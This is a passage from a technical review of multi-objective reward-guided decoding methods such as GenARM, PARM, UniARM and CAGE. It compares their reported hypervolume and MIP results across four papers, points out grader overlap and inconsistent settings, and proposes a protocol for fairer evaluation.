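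Xu and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter ARMs to steer a compressed version of Alpaca-65B, and measured win rates against the unsteered 65-billion-parameter model. Changing the weights changed the results on both attributes. They did not compare this with other methods because they lacked the resources to retrain the large model.

An advantage of this design over the later ones is that the plot shows whether steering helped at all, because a win rate of 50% on both attributes is the base model's level. The other three papers report no score for the unsteered model.

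### The safety task in four papers

The later papers use the same dataset and base models but grade the answers with two open reward models. They add a baseline, MOD, which fine-tunes one copy of the model per attribute and combines the copies' next-token scores according to the user's weights. The main text of the CAGE paper describes MOD as combining parameters, which is what Rewarded Soups does, but its appendix describes MOD correctly. In the table, GenARM refers to separate ARMs, and each pair of numbers is HV / MIP.

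| Alpaca-7B | Xu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | CAGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RL | level with GenARM | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | worse than GenARM | 69.8 / 1.40 | 68.5 / 1.61 | – |
| MOD | – | 90.0 / 2.15 | 88.7 / 2.36 | 114.1 / 0.513 |
| GenARM | front only | 99.3 / 0.80 | 97.7 / 1.78 | 110.7 / 0.506 |
| PARM | – | 113.4 / 2.59 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 102.6 / 0.502 |
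| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 / 3.58 | – |
| CAGE+ | – | – | – | 176.6 / 0.667 |
| CAGE | – | – | – | 261.3 / 0.795 |

The three papers that report numbers all compare GenARM and PARM, with conflicting results. PARM's HV is 14% higher in Lin and colleagues and 12% higher in Xie and colleagues, but GenARM's is 8% higher in the CAGE paper. The first two teams each propose a jointly trained ARM, so they had an incentive to find that joint training helps. The CAGE team had less reason to favor either method, since CAGE builds on GenARM's reward models and CAGE+ on PARM's.

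GenARM's MIP is also hard to explain. Xie and colleagues reran the four methods that Lin and colleagues had tested, using the same training settings but half the maximum response length. MIP rose by about 0.2 for Rewarded Soups, MOD and PARM, but by 0.98 for GenARM, although GenARM's HV hardly changed. A general effect of response length would explain a rise of about 0.2, but the rest must come from something specific to the GenARM runs, such as chance differences in training. PARM's lead over GenARM in MIP was 1.79 points in Lin and colleagues' results and 0.97 in Xie and colleagues', so the size of that lead is uncertain by a factor of about two.

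According to the CAGE paper's text, CAGE improves HV by more than 200% and MIP by more than 150%, but the paper's results show increases of 129% and 55% over MOD, the best baseline. The larger figures appear to be CAGE's scores as a percentage of MOD's (229% and 155%).

In the next test, 7-billion-parameter reward models steer the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca. The version of MOD for this setting uses small DPO-trained models to guide the large frozen model.

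| Alpaca-65B | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | CAGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD with small guides | 96.6 / 2.94 | – | – |
| GenARM | 114.8 / 1.81 | 111.7 / 1.99 | 262.2 / 0.722 |
| PARM | 121.7 / 3.46 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 222.0 / 0.657 |
| UniARM | – | 131.8 / 3.76 | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 356.3 / 0.828 |

Whether GenARM or PARM scores higher varies by paper here too. UniARM's lead over PARM in MIP falls from 0.83 points on the small base model to 0.24 on the large one. CAGE's lead over GenARM in HV falls from 136% to 36%.

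Moving from the small base model to the large one raises GenARM's HV by about 15% in the first two papers and by 137% in the CAGE paper. The reward models were the same in these tests, so a large part of the increase may come from the base model. A row for the unsteered Alpaca-65B would have shown whether it does. The CAGE paper may also have used a different reference point for each base model, in which case the two HVs can't be compared.

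### Helpfulness, harmlessness and humor

The three-attribute task uses prompts from HH-RLHF. The CAGE team used the same Llama 2 base model and TinyLLaMA guides as Lin and colleagues, while Xie and colleagues used larger Tulu 2 models.

| Three attributes | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | CAGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD with small guides | 42.9 / 0.92 | – | – |
| GenARM | 44.4 / 0.93 | 97.4 / 1.07 | 7.17 / 0.684 |
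| PARM | 82.1 / 1.42 | 119.2 / 1.21 | – |
| UniARM | – | 125.6 / 1.34 | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 7.26 / 0.723 |

Lin and colleagues report an HV for GenARM six times as high as the CAGE paper does, although both use the same base model and the same starting model for the guides. A gap that large probably comes from a difference in the reference point or the scale of the scores, so it is safer to compare numbers only within a column.

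PARM's HV is nearly double GenARM's in the first column and 22% higher in the second. The first result is better evidence for joint training because the joint ARM in that comparison had no extra training. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which makes the ARMs' exponents sum to 10 instead of 1, and stopped answers at 128 tokens. Their results are therefore for short answers under very strong steering.

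Overall, CAGE improves on GenARM by only 1.3% in HV and 0.039 in MIP, on 200 prompts. The gain also depends on which attributes the user trades off. When the user trades helpfulness against humor and ignores harmlessness, HV rises from 1.60 to 2.26. When the user trades harmlessness against humor, HV falls from 1.81 to 1.53 and MIP from 0.907 to 0.810. CAGE suggests that the equilibrium adds little in that case because the base model is already harmless enough, which could explain a small gain but not a loss.

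The choice of preference vectors matters more with three attributes. Of the 36 vectors that Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues use, 30 give at least one attribute a weight of zero, so their MIP results are weak evidence about users who want all three. CAGE uses 31 vectors, 13 of which give weight to every attribute.

### Why the papers disagree

The training scale $\beta_r$ can't explain why the ranking of GenARM and PARM on the safety task reverses between the three later papers, since all three set it to 0.01 for both attributes. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, used a different scale for each attribute. The exponents also differ between their tests and the later ones. In the later safety tests the exponents sum to 1, so the harmlessness ARM's exponent was never more than a fifth of the maximum that Xu and colleagues used.

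This matters for the main argument for joint training. Lin and colleagues observed that GenARM's results cluster and leave gaps along the front, and they attribute this to separate training. Poorly calibrated exponents would produce the same pattern. None of the three papers tried calibrating GenARM's exponents separately, so the advantage of joint training over well-calibrated separate ARMs is still unknown.

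Other settings for the 7-billion-parameter safety test differ as follows:

| | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | CAGE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Weights on helpfulness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| LoRA rank of GenARM | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A length limit cuts off detailed answers more often than refusals, so it can lower helpfulness scores at one end of the Pareto front. All four methods that Xie and colleagues reran had a slightly lower hypervolume (HV) under the shorter limit. But the CAGE team used the same limit as Xie and colleagues and still ranked GenARM and PARM differently.

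**Decoding.** The CAGE team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Changing the weights then changes the text only if it changes which token is most likely, so nearby preference vectors can give identical answers. Xie and colleagues don't state whether they sampled, but in their classroom example PARM gives the same refusal word for word at three different weights. Random sampling would almost never produce that, so they probably used greedy decoding too, and decoding is unlikely to explain the reversal between these two papers.

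**Range of weights.** Results in the CAGE paper's appendix suggest that HV depends heavily on which weights are tested. With 50 candidate tokens and weights from 0.1 to 0.8, CAGE's HV is 261. With weights spaced 0.2 apart over the whole range, it is 329 with 20 candidates and 328 with 100. The number of candidates makes almost no difference there, so the increase of about 25% probably comes from the weights. For CAGE+, the equivalent increase is 44% to 54%. Both increases are larger than any gap between GenARM and PARM at this model size. The CAGE team also trained PARM mainly on extreme weights and then left the most extreme ones out of the test, which may have put PARM at a disadvantage.

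**Score normalization.** On the safety task, every MIP in the CAGE paper lies between 0.50 and 0.83, while the other two papers report values up to 3.76, apparently computed from raw scores. Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 would produce MIPs like CAGE's, but they could not produce an HV above 1, and the paper reports one of 261. The two measures may therefore use different scales, though the paper describes no rescaling for either. If the MIPs do come from rescaled scores, the baselines' values of 0.50 to 0.51 are about what a system would get by scoring near 0.5 on both dimensions regardless of the weights.

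**Steering strength.** Raising CAGE's constant $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.4 weakens its steering and lowers its HV on the wider range of weights from 271 to 219, so some of its advantage in HV comes from stronger steering. MIP stays at about 0.78. Even at $\tau = 0.4$, CAGE multiplies its incentives by 2.5, so the appendix contains no comparison with GenARM at equal strength.

Chance may account for part of the remaining disagreement. If harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 15 across prompts, which is plausible given the examples, an average over 1,500 prompts has a standard error of about 0.4. Comparing methods on the same prompts cancels some of this error but not the variation between training runs, and no paper reports repeated runs.

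### Graders that also supply labels or guidance

A reward model that grades the answers should have no other role in the experiment. Otherwise, a method can score well by learning the grader's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues come closest to this standard. They trained their ARMs on the dataset's preference labels and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. On the safety task, Lin and colleagues also trained on the dataset's labels, but their two graders come from the research group that made the dataset. The graders may therefore share some of the labels' biases, such as a preference for a certain style of refusal.

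On the three-attribute task, the same reward models appear to have supplied the training labels and graded the results. The appendices of Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues list only one set of reward models per task. This overlap raises the scores of all the ARMs, but it doesn't obviously favor one way of training them over another.

UniARM has an extra advantage because its loss on the overall preference uses the graders' numerical scores. This explains only part of its lead, since UniARM trained without this loss also beat PARM in the ablation.

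The CAGE paper is inconsistent on this point. According to its main text, the two safety graders served "both for initial reward assignment and final evaluation." If that means they supplied the rewards during generation, CAGE was optimizing the same scores used to evaluate it, while GenARM and PARM relied on what they had learned from labels. The comparison would then measure the effect of access to the graders, and an HV of 261 against 111 would not be evidence for the equilibrium.

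In the appendix, however, CAGE's rewards come from GenARM's reward models, and a table lists Alpaca-7B as the source of guidance. This description is more detailed and fits the rest of the method, so it is probably correct. If so, CAGE and GenARM use the same ARMs, so any bias in the labels affects both, and the main flaw in the comparison is the difference in steering strength. Developers who want to rely on the result should check the code to see which model supplies the rewards.

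### A protocol for a fair test

A fair test of separate ARMs, a joint ARM and any new way of combining rewards could go as follows:

1. Use the same base model, starting model and training pairs for every method, and the same number of passes over the data. Choose each method's training scale on validation prompts, with equal effort for each. Train every model at least three times with different random seeds.
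2. Choose graders that had no part in labeling, guidance or calibration. Have people, or a judge from a different model family, compare a few hundred pairs of answers to check that the graders' rankings hold up.
3. Calibrate the exponents of the separate ARMs on validation prompts. Then match the methods' overall strength by their KL divergence from the base model, which one can estimate by sampling responses and averaging the difference between their steered and unsteered log-probabilities.
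4. Add the unsteered base model, the base model with an untrained guide, and a system that uses its best single setting for every user. A method whose MIP doesn't beat the last of these gives users little reason to set weights at all.
5. Fix the preference vectors in advance and include the extremes. For two attributes, steps of 0.1 give 11 vectors. For three, steps of 0.2 give 21, but only 6 of them give weight to every attribute, so add some more near equal weights. Use the same number for every method, because an additional point can raise HV but never lower it.
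6. Generate answers to the same prompts with the same decoding method and length limit. Report the average length and the share of answers that the limit cut off.
7. Put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the base model's mean on each attribute and dividing by its standard deviation. Choose the reference point before looking at the results, for example three standard deviations below the base model's mean on every attribute. Repeat the calculation with a second reference point to see whether the ranking changes.
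8. Report HV, MIP and the control part of MIP, along with the share of individual answers that pass a threshold on every attribute. Label each point on the front with its preference vector, so that readers can see whether the points come in the right order.
9. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling the prompts. In each resample, keep all methods' answers to a prompt together, recompute the differences between methods, and repeat this for each training seed.
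10. Publish the answers and their scores, so that others can recompute the results with a different reference point or grader.

The full test can take days for slow methods. CAGE took 18.6 hours on one GPU to answer 1,000 prompts at a single preference vector, so 11 vectors would take eight and a half days for each training seed. A first round with five vectors and 200 prompts would take 18.6 hours. That is enough to check whether the points come in the right order and whether the method beats a fixed setting by a wide margin.
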